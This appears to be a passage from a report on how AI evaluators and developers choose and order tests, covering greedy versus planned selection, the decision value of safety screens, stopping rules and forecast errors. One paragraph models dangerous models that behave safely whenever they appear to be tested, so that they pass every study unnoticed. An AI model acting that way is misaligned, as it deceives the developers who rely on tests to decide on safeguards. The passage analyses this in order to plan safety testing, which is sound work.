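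Better hints also limit the loss. Suppose each build's hint is right 60% of the time, and so provides 0.03 bits at a cost of 3. A greedy evaluator would then pass over the build only for a test that provides at least 0.01 bits per unit of cost. Such a test reaches 95% confidence after about 100 runs, and the evaluator would spend up to 14 times the cost of building, which is a large but limited waste. The theorem therefore applies much better to writing tasks and recruiting volunteers than to improving an agent's tools, where every trial run provides some information.

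As with the robot trials, the evaluator can score the whole chain as one option if they know what it contains. Two builds and an exact test provide 1 bit for 7 units of budget, or 0.14 bits per unit, about 500 times the rate of the weak test. An evaluator who lists "fine-tune the system and test it again" as a single candidate can choose it without looking further ahead.

Evaluations are harder to choose when several share the same preparation. Suppose a simulated office network costs 6 units to build and makes three tests possible, each costing 1 unit and providing 0.3 bits of information about a separate question. Building the network for any one test yields 0.3/7, or 0.04 bits per unit of cost. If the evaluator's other tests yield 0.06 bits per unit, the network looks like a poor choice. But all three tests together yield 0.9/9, or 0.10 bits per unit, so the evaluator should build it.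 To avoid wrongly rejecting the network, the evaluator has to score tests that depend on the same preparation as a group and count the shared cost once.

Evaluations of different systems may also share preparation. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two levels of ability a new system has. It would pass 97% of runs on the existing tasks at the lower level and 99% at the higher one, compared with 40% and 70% on new, longer tasks. By Wald's approximation, reaching 95% confidence takes about 240 runs on the existing tasks and 14 on the new ones. At $10 per run on the existing tasks and $50 on the new ones, the totals are about $2,400 and $700, so the new tasks save about $1,700 per system.

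If the new tasks cost $10,000 to write and to time, they aren't worth building for one system, but they pay for themselves by the sixth. This may understate their value, because a few broken tasks among the existing ones could hide a difference of two percentage points however many runs the evaluator pays for. An evaluator who sets a separate budget for each system will never build the new tasks. One who plans across systems has to judge whether six will arrive before the new tasks become too easy, as the existing ones did.

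## Safety testing that ends in a decision

Developers often test a model before release to decide whether it needs extra safeguards. An evaluation is then useful only if its result could change that decision, so the most informative test may not be the most useful. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which focuses on cybersecurity, recommends starting from the decision when designing a safety evaluation, because a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a very risky choice.

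Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing it without safeguards loses 100 if it is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. Safeguards cost 10 in either case and prevent the loss. The developer has two tests and can run each of them once:

- A *screen*, such as an automated set of questions, costs 1. It catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 30% of safe ones.
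- A *study*, such as a trial with human volunteers, costs 2.5 and is right 95% of the time, whether the model is dangerous or safe.

The test results are independent given whether the model is dangerous. Without any testing, the expected loss from release is 20, so the developer should choose safeguards, which carry a loss of 10. Safeguards are the better choice whenever the probability of danger is above 10%.

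The *decision value* of a test t is the amount by which its result should lower the expected cost of the best action:

value(t) = min over a of E[cost of a] − E[min over a of E[cost of a | result of t]]

where a is either releasing the model as it is or adding safeguards. Krause and Guestrin trace this measure to work by Howard in 1966. The study comes out positive 23% of the time, and the developer then adds safeguards. Otherwise the developer releases the model, and 1% of the time that model is dangerous. The expected cost of the decision is therefore 0.23 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.3, which makes the study worth 10 − 3.3 = 6.7 before its own cost. A perfect test would reduce the cost to 0.2 × 10 = 2, so no programme of testing could be worth more than 8.

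A test can provide information without having any decision value, as is the case for the screen once the study is complete. If the study is positive, the probability of danger rises to 83%. Running the screen next would provide 0.19 bits of information, slightly more than the 0.18 bits it would have provided at the start. But even a negative screen would leave the probability of danger at 40%, so the developer would still add safeguards. If the study is negative, a positive screen would raise the probability only from 1.3% to 3.8%, and the developer would still release the model.

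Engineers who assess ships and buildings face a similar problem, since safety rules usually set an upper limit on the probability of failure. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, Agrell and Dahl (2020) choose expensive simulations and physical experiments to estimate that probability with as few resources as possible. They separate natural variation, such as in wind and waves, from uncertainty that more experiments could reduce. Similarly, an AI evaluator can use more runs to better estimate a model's 2% success rate at some attack, but not to determine whether the next attempt will succeed. Agrell and Dahl formulate their problem as dynamic programming, but the method they implement looks only one step ahead.

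### A cheap screen and a costly study

To find the best plan that starts with the screen, the developer works backwards from each possible result.

The screen has a 42% chance of being positive, and a positive result raises the probability of danger to 43%. Adding safeguards immediately would then cost 10. Running the study first would cost 2.5 and reduce the expected cost of the decision to 6.5, for a total of 9, so the study is worth running.

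A negative screen lowers the probability of danger to 3.4%. The expected loss is then 3.45 if the developer releases the model immediately and 3.48 if it runs the study first. The developer should therefore release the model without the study, although the difference is small.

The table compares this plan with running the study alone. The last column shows the same plan with a better screen that catches 98% of dangerous models with the same false alarm rate.

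| Expected cost | Study alone | Screen, then study if positive | Better screen, then study if positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2.50 | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| Safeguards | 2.30 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| Dangerous models released | 1.00 | 2.90 | 1.38 |
| Total | 5.80 | 6.78 | 5.45 |

With the original screen, the developer should go straight to the study. Screening first saves 0.45 on testing and 0.47 on safeguards, but it adds 1.90 in losses from dangerous models because either test can miss one. Screening first and then running the study misses 14.5% of dangerous models, compared with 5% when the developer runs only the study.

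A developer who chooses tests greedily will pick a different test depending on how the rule treats cost. The screen has a decision value of 3.8 and costs 1, while the study has a decision value of 6.7 and costs 2.5. Choosing by value per unit of cost favours the screen, 3.8 to 2.68, and leads to the plan that costs 6.78. Choosing by value minus cost favours the study, 4.2 to 2.8, and leads to the best plan. Subtracting makes more sense here because the developer keeps whatever it doesn't spend on tests. Dividing is better suited to a fixed budget that the developer has to spend.

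The study is also the better choice by information gain per unit of cost, at 0.197 bits to 0.183. This agreement is partly luck, because the information gain would be the same whether a dangerous release caused a loss of 20 or 2,000.

With the better screen, the best plan is to screen first. Screening first becomes best once the screen catches about 96% of dangerous models, but a developer who chooses by value minus cost switches to it only at about 98%. Between those rates, this greedy developer still picks the study because the rule scores the screen as if it were the last test. If the screen catches 97%, the greedy developer's cost is 5.80 and the planner's is 5.62, which is 3% less. With the original screen, choosing the wrong greedy rule cost 17% more than the best plan.

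Planning matters more when danger is rarer. If p is the initial probability that the model is dangerous, the two plans with the original screen have expected costs of

study alone: 3 + 14p

screen, then study if positive: 1.9 + 24.4p

Screening first is cheaper than the study alone when p is below about 11%, because most models are then safe and many of them don't need the study. At p = 5%, screening first costs 3.12 and the study alone costs 3.70. Below about 2.5%, releasing the model without any test is cheaper still.

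At p = 5%, every greedy rule above wrongly picks the study over the screen. The study has a decision value of 3.8 and the screen 1.2, and the study ranks higher both per unit of cost and after subtracting cost. It also provides more bits per unit of cost. The developer therefore pays 19% more than a planner would. The screen's main benefit is that it shows when the study is unnecessary, and a rule that considers only one step leaves that benefit out. As with a chain of enabling steps, listing "screen, then study if positive" as a single option would avoid the mistake.

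Raising the price of the study does not always strengthen the case for two stages. At p = 20%, with the original screen, the two-stage plan is not the best choice at any study price. If the study costs more than 3.5, it is not worth running after a positive screen, because adding safeguards immediately is cheaper. If it costs more than 3.9, using the screen alone is the best plan.

### When one failed test settles the matter

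Under some release rules, a simple formula gives the best order of tests. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards if a model fails any one of a list of safety tests, where failing means that the model shows dangerous behaviour. The developer can stop at the first failure. If the results are independent, the expected cost of testing is lowest when the developer runs the tests in increasing order of

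cost / probability of failure

Test A costs 1 and the model has a 10% chance of failing it, so its ratio of cost to failure probability is 10. Test B costs 4 and the model has a 50% chance of failing it, so its ratio is 8. Starting with B has an expected cost of 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and starting with A has an expected cost of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The developer should therefore start with B, even though it costs four times as much.

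The proof only requires swapping two neighbouring tests. Let c be a test's cost and q its probability of failure. Running A before B is cheaper if

c_A + (1 − q_A) c_B < c_B + (1 − q_B) c_A

which simplifies to c_A/q_A < c_B/q_B. In a longer list, swapping two neighbours doesn't affect the cost of the tests before or after them. The developer can therefore improve any list that is out of order until the ratios increase from start to finish. With ten tests there are about 3.6 million possible orders, but the developer needs to calculate only ten ratios.

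A ratio like this is an *index*, a score for each option that doesn't depend on the other options. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits the rule to Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane, who found it independently in the 1960s. Although the rule scores one test at a time, as greedy selection does, no plan can do better in this setting.

An index can also account for a step that a test requires. Suppose a third test costs 1 and the model has a 50% chance of failing it, but the developer must first spend 3 to build a test environment. The build cannot produce a failure, so if it were ranked separately, its ratio would be infinite and it would come last. Ranked together, the build and the test have a ratio of (3 + 1)/0.5 = 8, which puts them ahead of A. Efficient methods exist for some patterns of prerequisites, but finding the best order is strongly NP-hard in general.

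Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews extensions of the rule. In one, the developer adds safeguards only if the model fails at least k of n tests. The developer makes two lists, one in order of cost divided by the probability of failure and the other in order of cost divided by the probability of passing. The best next test is any that is among the first k on the failure list and the first n − k + 1 on the passing list. At least one test always qualifies, because the two groups contain n + 1 places between them and there are only n tests. (The review states this with the two lists swapped, but the version here agrees with its own rule for a single failure.)

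Suppose the developer adds safeguards if the model fails at least two of A, B and a third test, C, which costs 2 and which the model has a 40% chance of failing. The order is C, B, A on the failure list and A, C, B on the passing list. Only C is in the first two on both lists, so the developer starts there. The developer then runs B if the model fails C, because one more failure would be enough to require safeguards, and A if the model passes, because one more pass would rule them out. The expected cost is 4.64, compared with 4.68 for the best plan that starts with A and 5.90 for the best plan that starts with B. The developer doesn't have to search through possible plans, even though the second test depends on the first result.

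Independence is a strong assumption for AI evaluations, because a model that fails one safety test is usually more likely to fail another. In the screen-and-study case, the results are independent only if the developer knows whether the model is dangerous. Otherwise, a positive screen raises the chance of a positive study from 23% to 44%. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when results can depend on one another, even if one failure decides the outcome, though one method is guaranteed to cost at most four times the minimum. The developer also needs to know each test's probability of failure, which *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) calls a significant drawback.

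### Searching for the strongest method

Evaluators face a related problem when they compare several ways to bring out a model's full ability and will use only the best one in the final test. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of it in 1979. In his problem, a searcher can open any of several boxes, pays a cost for each, and keeps the best prize found. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe his solution. Each box has a *reservation value* σ, which solves

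cost of opening = E[max(prize − σ, 0)]

If the searcher already has a prize worth σ, opening the box breaks even on average. The best policy is to open boxes in decreasing order of σ and stop when the best prize so far is worth at least as much as the σ of every unopened box.

In Weitzman's example, restated for an evaluator, a reliable fine-tuning method costs 15 to try and is worth either 55 or 100, with equal probability. A risky method costs 20 to try and has a 20% chance of being worth 240, but is otherwise worth nothing. Considered separately, the reliable method looks better, with an expected value after costs of 62.5 compared with 28. But the risky method has a higher reservation value, 140 compared with 70, so the evaluator should try it first.

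This order has an expected value of 78. If the evaluator starts with the reliable method, the risky one is worth trying afterwards whatever the result, and the expected value is 75. As with the screen, the first test is useful partly because it sometimes makes the second unnecessary.

The order for safety tests is a special case of Weitzman's rule. If finding a failure is worth R and a test has cost c and failure probability q, the equation becomes c = q(R − σ), so

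σ = R − c/q

The test with the lowest ratio of cost to failure probability therefore has the highest reservation value. Weitzman's rule also determines when the evaluator should stop looking for a failure. If finding a failure is worth 9, test B has a reservation value of 1 and test A has a reservation value of −1, so the evaluator should run B and skip A.

Beyhaghi and Cai report that an index still gives the best policy when the searcher must complete several stages of inspection before taking a prize. But a developer deciding on a release can act after only the screen, or without any test. When a searcher may take a prize without opening its box, finding the best policy is NP-hard. The searcher can still guarantee 80% of the best possible value by deciding in advance which boxes to open before taking their prizes.

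Deadlines can also make Weitzman's order a poor choice. Suppose the evaluator can try the reliable method only this week, perhaps because access to the hardware is about to end. Trying the risky method first would lose that chance and reduce the expected value to 28, while starting with the reliable method still gives 75. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which the loss is arbitrarily large. An evaluator with only brief access before a release should therefore check which tests will still be possible later, and then rank them.

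### When to stop repeating a test

For the release decision, the developer should stop testing when no further testing is worth its cost. In the worked case, that happens after one study. A second study with independent errors would cost 2.5, but after a negative first result it would lower the expected loss by only 0.62. After a positive first result it would not lower the expected loss at all, because even a negative second result would leave the probability of danger at 20%.

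Evaluators need a different kind of rule if they want to measure a model's success rate rather than make a single decision. AISI's optstop tool applies such a rule. It tracks a credible interval, the range that should contain the success rate with a given probability, which is 97% by default. It does this for each task and for the benchmark as a whole, and it ends testing under either of two rules:

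1. *Precision.* The interval is narrower than a target chosen by the evaluator, such as 5 percentage points.
2. *Stabilisation.* The interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to its recent widths and checks whether the slope is close to zero.

If neither condition holds, the evaluator runs the full planned budget.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, with three types of scoring and three levels of performance. Nearly all the settings had 200 tasks and ten repeats, or 2,000 planned trials. Pilditch ran every trial and recorded when optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

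A stricter task-by-task comparison showed that the short and full runs were equivalent in six settings, but it was inconclusive in the other three. When Pilditch pooled all nine, the average difference was only 0.0003.

An evaluator's savings depend on how many unnecessary trials the original plan included. In smaller experiments with 100 tasks and five repeats, savings at the same precision ranged from 46% to 80%. The nine settings used short questions and writing tasks with models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they provide little evidence about agent tasks that take hours.

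The intervals may also be too narrow. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail results, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A developer who uses such an interval to show that a model is below a safety limit would be wrong more often than the interval suggests. The comparisons with full runs don't measure this risk, because they show how well a shortened run reproduces the full score, not how often either run would lead to the wrong release decision.

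Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare. If a model succeeds at an attack in 0.5% of attempts, the chance of seeing no successes is 55% in 120 attempts but 1% in 910. To guard against this, optstop requires more evidence when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so a target of 5 percentage points effectively becomes 1. It also requires the slope to be five times closer to zero before it treats the interval as stable.

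None of the nine settings activated this guard, because even the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the guard, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the tool stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But in that test the guard activated for any estimate below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% might not activate the guard at the default, so an evaluator looking for rare but dangerous successes may want to raise the threshold.

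A rule that stops testing at a set precision can also stop too late or too early for a decision. Suppose a developer has promised safeguards if a model's success rate is above 20%. If the model succeeds in 24 of its first 40 attempts, a rough 97% interval runs from 43% to 77%. The decision is already clear, but narrowing the interval to 5 points would take about 1,800 attempts. If the success rate is 21%, the interval reaches that width after about 1,250 attempts but runs from about 18.5% to 23.5%, so testing would end before the developer knew whether the rate was above 20%. Pilditch distinguishes optstop from rules that stop once the evidence favours one hypothesis strongly enough, which would suit this developer better.

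### How developers stage their tests

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes both cheap and costly tests. The cheap ones measure how well a model does on proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful activity, and the costly ones are trials with human participants.

Because developers can't run evaluations constantly, they also use a *safety buffer*. A model that passes should still be far enough from a dangerous capability that it won't reach it unnoticed before the next round of tests. Anthropic expressed this distance in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Another option was a number of months. This reasoning is practical and doesn't derive the buffer's size from error rates or costs.

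Cheap tests of this kind tend to have the same pattern of errors as the screen. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises an argument by Righetti that a model without a tested capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that has it isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A negative screening result is therefore more reliable than a positive one, which is a reason to follow up a positive result with a study.

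The same source contrasts Righetti, who assumes policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide evidence of safety. In the worked case, this disagreement is about what the developer should do without any tests. If the chance of danger is 20%, the developer adds safeguards unless the evidence shows they are unnecessary, whereas at 5% it releases the model unless the evidence shows a danger.

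The worked case also shows how a developer could quantify the buffer. A dangerous model that the screen misses costs 100. One that it catches costs an average of 17, which covers the study, the safeguards and the chance that the study misses it too. Flagging a safe model costs an average of 3, mostly for the study. Each additional dangerous model that the screen catches therefore saves an average of 83, enough to offset about 27 additional false alarms.

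A developer could make the screen more cautious by lowering the score at which it flags a model. Suppose this raises the share of dangerous models it catches from 90% to 98%. If a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, screening first would then cost less than the study alone as long as the screen flagged no more than about 44% of safe models.

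## Whether the forecast behind a plan can be trusted

To score a test before running it, an evaluator has to forecast its results. Greedy selection and planning both need this forecast, but a planner also uses it to work out what later tests will be worth, so one error can affect several steps.

In the screen-and-study case, suppose the developer believes the screen catches 98% of dangerous models. Screening first, then running the study after a positive result, should cost 5.45 in total, compared with 5.80 for the study alone. If the screen really catches 90%, the plan costs 6.78, which is 0.98 more than the study alone instead of the expected 0.35 less.

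If s is the share of dangerous models that the screen catches, the plan's expected cost is

21.72 − 16.6s

Each percentage point of error therefore costs about 0.17, and screening first is worthwhile only if s is above 95.9%. A developer that can't tell whether s is 98% or 90% should screen first only if it is at least 74% sure that s is 98%. Starting from even odds, it would have to see the screen catch 13 dangerous models in a row to become that sure, and few developers have that many models they already know to be dangerous.

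Forecast errors also don't cancel out, because the evaluator chooses whichever option looks best. Suppose 100 tests each provide 0.30 bits of information, but the evaluator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate will be about 0.55 bits on average, so the evaluator will almost certainly prefer that test to one known to provide 0.40. A planner compares many more options, so it has more chances to pick an overrated one, although plans that share tests share some of their errors.

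### Forecasts for new models

On MMLU, Smola's correlations forecast the accuracy of the chosen benchmarks almost exactly. BenchPress covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but two thirds of the scores are missing. For five benchmarks chosen there by explained variance, the forecast R² was 0.756 but the actual R² was −0.085, slightly worse than always guessing the earlier models' average. Five random benchmarks had an R² of 0.120, though the difference was not significant.

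Missing scores for the held-out models account for only about 0.19 of the 0.84 gap. Most of the rest seems to come from how the correlations were estimated, since few models have scores on both benchmarks in any given pair. Estimating them another way raised R² to 0.301, still less than half of the original forecast.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose paper introduced BenchPress, use features of the benchmark and the model, along with how much different predictors disagree, to estimate how reliable a prediction is.

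An evaluator needs such warnings because a forecast with a small typical error can still be far off on some benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) predicted hidden scores on agent benchmarks from scores on the other benchmarks, with a median error of 6.3 points, compared with 11.7 for guessing each benchmark's average. But the error was 22 points for ResearchCodeBench and 20 for FinanceAgent, which measure abilities that the other benchmarks cover poorly.

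New models are often stronger than the ones an evaluator has already tested. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested how this affects 11 methods of estimating a model's full benchmark score from 50 of its answers. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In one condition, they split the models at random into "earlier" and "new" ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

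| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response theory combined with a weighted average (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions, corrected regression (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression that did best on similar models had almost three times the error of a plain average on stronger ones when both used 50 questions. Going from 50 to 200 questions reduced the regression's error only from 12.8 to 11.1, while the plain average's error fell from 4.6 to 2.0. The regression was fitted on weak models, and the relationship it found between a few answers and the full score did not hold for stronger ones.

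A more thorough search for questions made little difference. Trying 10,000 random sets instead of one reduced the error by 0.2 points on similar models and 0.8 on stronger ones.

The second condition is severe because it leaves a gap between the two groups of models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also tried a version without the gap, in which the earlier models came from the bottom 70%. It reports the same overall pattern on seven datasets. Apart from AIPW, the methods that learned from earlier models did worse than a plain average of scores on random questions, though GP-IRT lost much less accuracy than the others.

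GP-IRT's result is somewhat reassuring for adaptive testing, which uses the same kind of statistical model. When the new AI models were stronger, GP-IRT lost its advantage over random questions but did not make the very large errors that the regressions made.

### A production agent that kept changing

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a more gradual change. The system is a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, and its developers repeatedly test it on 519 questions. A full run takes about three hours. The paper calibrated several methods on 287 runs from the first 28 days, then tested them on 287 runs from the next 24 days. The table shows the average error in the estimated pass rate, in percentage points.

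| Questions run | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |

The adaptive test in the table chooses questions greedily by Fisher information. It assumes that the agent has a single ability and that all questions discriminate equally well. It was less accurate than random sampling at every budget up to 75 questions.

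A second adaptive test allowed for several abilities and for differences in discrimination. It also chose one question at a time, but it beat random sampling at every budget, with an error of 1.97 points after 100 questions and 1.03 after 200. Whether greedy selection helped or hurt therefore depended on the quality of the forecast. Some of the harm may have come from estimating the score rather than choosing the questions, because the adaptive tests also predict answers to the questions they skip.

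She and Lin also tried skipping questions with predictable results and reusing the usual verdicts for those questions. An evaluator who maximises information gain would skip the same questions, since a predictable result has almost no expected gain. Even when they reused a verdict only if it had been the same in every run over the past week, the error was 0.81 points with 82% of the questions run, so some verdicts that had looked certain must have changed. Random sampling had a smaller error, 0.69 points, with only 77% of the questions run.

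The developers chose the fixed subset for everyday use, although the better adaptive test was more accurate. A fixed subset's questions can run in parallel, and the developers can compare results on the same questions across runs. The subset also worked on five other families of agents without recalibration. With 200 questions, its error on those families was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling.

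Calibrating on the 14 runs from a single day worked almost as well as using all four weeks. She and Lin suggest this is because the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a new model that is much more capable than its predecessors.

### Further sources of error

Question banks go out of date. The error of the adaptive test ATLAS rose by half when Li, Tang and colleagues applied an old calibration to later models. Questions can also leak into training data, which raises some models' scores and distorts the correlations.

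Smola simulated such a leak by raising the scores of 30% of the models on one MMLU subject by 20 percentage points. Under entropy, the subject rose from last place among the 57 to a median of tenth, because the leak made its scores harder to predict from the others and entropy ranks less predictable subjects higher. Under facility location, it fell from third to a median of fourteenth.

Even with a correct forecast, the evaluator may miscalculate a test's value. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual simulation estimates of expected information gain are noisy and biased. The bias can be worse for long plans. For example, the measure used in deep adaptive design cannot exceed 4 bits if it compares the true value with 15 alternatives. That limit matters little for a single pass-or-fail test, which provides at most 1 bit,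 but a planner comparing two sequences worth 5 and 7 bits may see almost no difference between them.

A harder problem arises if a system behaves differently when it is under test. In the screen-and-study case, suppose a share h of dangerous models behave safely in anything that looks like a test. The expected cost of running the study alone is then

5.80 + 17.1h

If h is 10%, the cost is 7.51. Repeating the study doesn't help because these models pass every time. If h is above about 25%, the cost exceeds 10, and the developer should add safeguards without testing. A developer that hasn't considered this possibility won't notice it, because these models' results look the same as those of safe models.

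### Replanning and random tests

The simplest remedy is to plan again after each result. This corrects a mistaken belief about the system, but it corrects a mistaken forecast only if the evaluator treats parts of the forecast, such as the screen's catch rate, as unknown and collects results that help estimate them. A developer that overrates the screen and runs the study only after a positive screen will keep overrating it no matter how often it replans, because it never sees which dangerous models the screen missed.

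The developer could instead run the study on a random sample of the models that the screen clears. If the screen catches 90% of dangerous models, each such audit adds only 0.03 to the expected cost, because it sometimes prevents a dangerous release. If the screen catches 98%, each audit adds 2.39.

The audits would take a long time to reveal which rate is right, because the study would be positive for 8.1% of the cleared models in the first case and 5.6% in the second, and most of those positives would be false alarms. By Wald's approximation, telling the two rates apart with 95% confidence would take more than 500 audits, whereas testing the screen on models already known to be dangerous would take roughly 30 to 50 models. The developer might do better to fine-tune some models to have the dangerous capability and test the screen on them, provided that they resemble the models it wants to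 catch.

Random tests are more useful for estimating a benchmark score, because every answer is informative. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) starts with the model's average on random questions and adjusts it if those questions seem easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a model gets 70% of 50 random questions right, and the regression predicts it would do 6 points worse on the others. For a large benchmark, the estimate is about 64%. Only the difference between the predictions for the two sets of questions matters, so the estimate doesn't change if the regression's predictions are too low by the same amount for every question.

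An evaluator who chooses questions adaptively could reserve part of the budget for random ones and use them in this way. The correction is usually slightly more accurate than a plain average. Zhang and colleagues found that, on stronger models, AIPW reduced the error by an average of 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200. A small random sample is also a weak check on a forecast. With 50 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points, so the evaluator could easily miss a 5-point error in the forecast.

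She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any significant change to an agent's model, prompts or tools, and occasionally running the full benchmark to compare the result with the estimate. A full run is practical when it takes three hours, but much less so when it takes weeks.

### Planning for the worst case

*Robust design* allows for a wrong forecast from the start. Abdulsamad and colleagues assume that the true probabilities may differ from the forecast by a limited amount. They look for the experiment that provides the most information in the worst case within that limit.

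A setting α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the evaluator trusts the forecast. After a result x, the new belief is proportional to

p(θ) · p(x | θ)^α

With α = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With α = ½ and even odds, a test that is right 90% of the time leaves the evaluator 75% confident in its result instead of 90%. For a test with a limited number of possible results, the robust version of expected information gain is

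α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σₓ [Σ_θ p(θ) p(x | θ)^α]^(1/α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary expected gain.

The robust measure can change which test is best. Suppose test A always gives a verdict and is right 90% of the time, while test B gives the right verdict half the time and is otherwise inconclusive. Starting from even odds, the ordinary expected gain is 0.53 bits for A and 0.50 for B, so an evaluator who trusts the forecast chooses A. With α = ½, the robust measure is 0.32 bits for A and 0.42 for B, so an evaluator who uses it chooses B.

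B does well partly because the evaluator assumes that B never gives a wrong verdict. The method measures the distance between the forecast and the truth by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is infinite if something happens that the forecast had ruled out. The worst case therefore never includes a wrong verdict from B. Likewise, a developer whose forecast gives zero probability to models that hide a capability gets no protection against them.

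The evaluator must also choose α before seeing any data. Abdulsamad and colleagues compare this to choosing a prior, since both depend on judgement. As α approaches zero, the robust gain of every test falls to zero, so an evaluator who is too cautious has no basis for choosing between tests.

### Whether greedy selection is safer

Greedy selection relies only on a forecast of the next result, and it is sometimes safer than planning. If developers believe the screen catches 97% of dangerous models, one who plans will screen first, while one who greedily maximises value minus cost will run the study. If the true rate is 90%, the greedy developer pays 5.80 and the planner pays 6.78.

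This is largely luck. The greedy developer also starts with the screen if it believes the rate is 98%. A developer that chooses by value per unit of cost starts with the screen even when it knows the rate is 90%. The poor results on BenchPress and the failure of the one-ability adaptive test also came from greedy selection.

None of these studies compares greedy selection with a planned sequence when the forecast is wrong by a known amount. The closest comparison is Li, Gibbons and Ročková's cognitive test, where a policy trained on simulated people still beat greedy information gain on real people's answers. But the question properties came from those same people, so the forecast was probably better than the one an evaluator would have for a new kind of AI system.

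An evaluator can calculate how wrong the forecast would have to be before the plan did worse than a simpler alternative. If the chance of danger is 20% and a developer expects the screen to catch 98%, the plan does worse once that estimate is only about two percentage points too high. If the chance of danger is 5%, screening first beats the study alone as long as the screen catches more than 76%, so an estimate of 90% could be almost 14 points too high and screening first would still be better.

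The margin is far larger in Hassoon and Dredze's problem, where two builds and an exact test use as much of the budget as 7 runs, while the weak test takes about 3,300 runs. Building would be worthwhile even if the exact test had only a 1% chance of working, as long as the evaluator could tell when it had failed and go back to the weak test. The greedy evaluator's choice is more sensitive to forecast errors, because a test even slightly weaker than expected would need many times as many runs.
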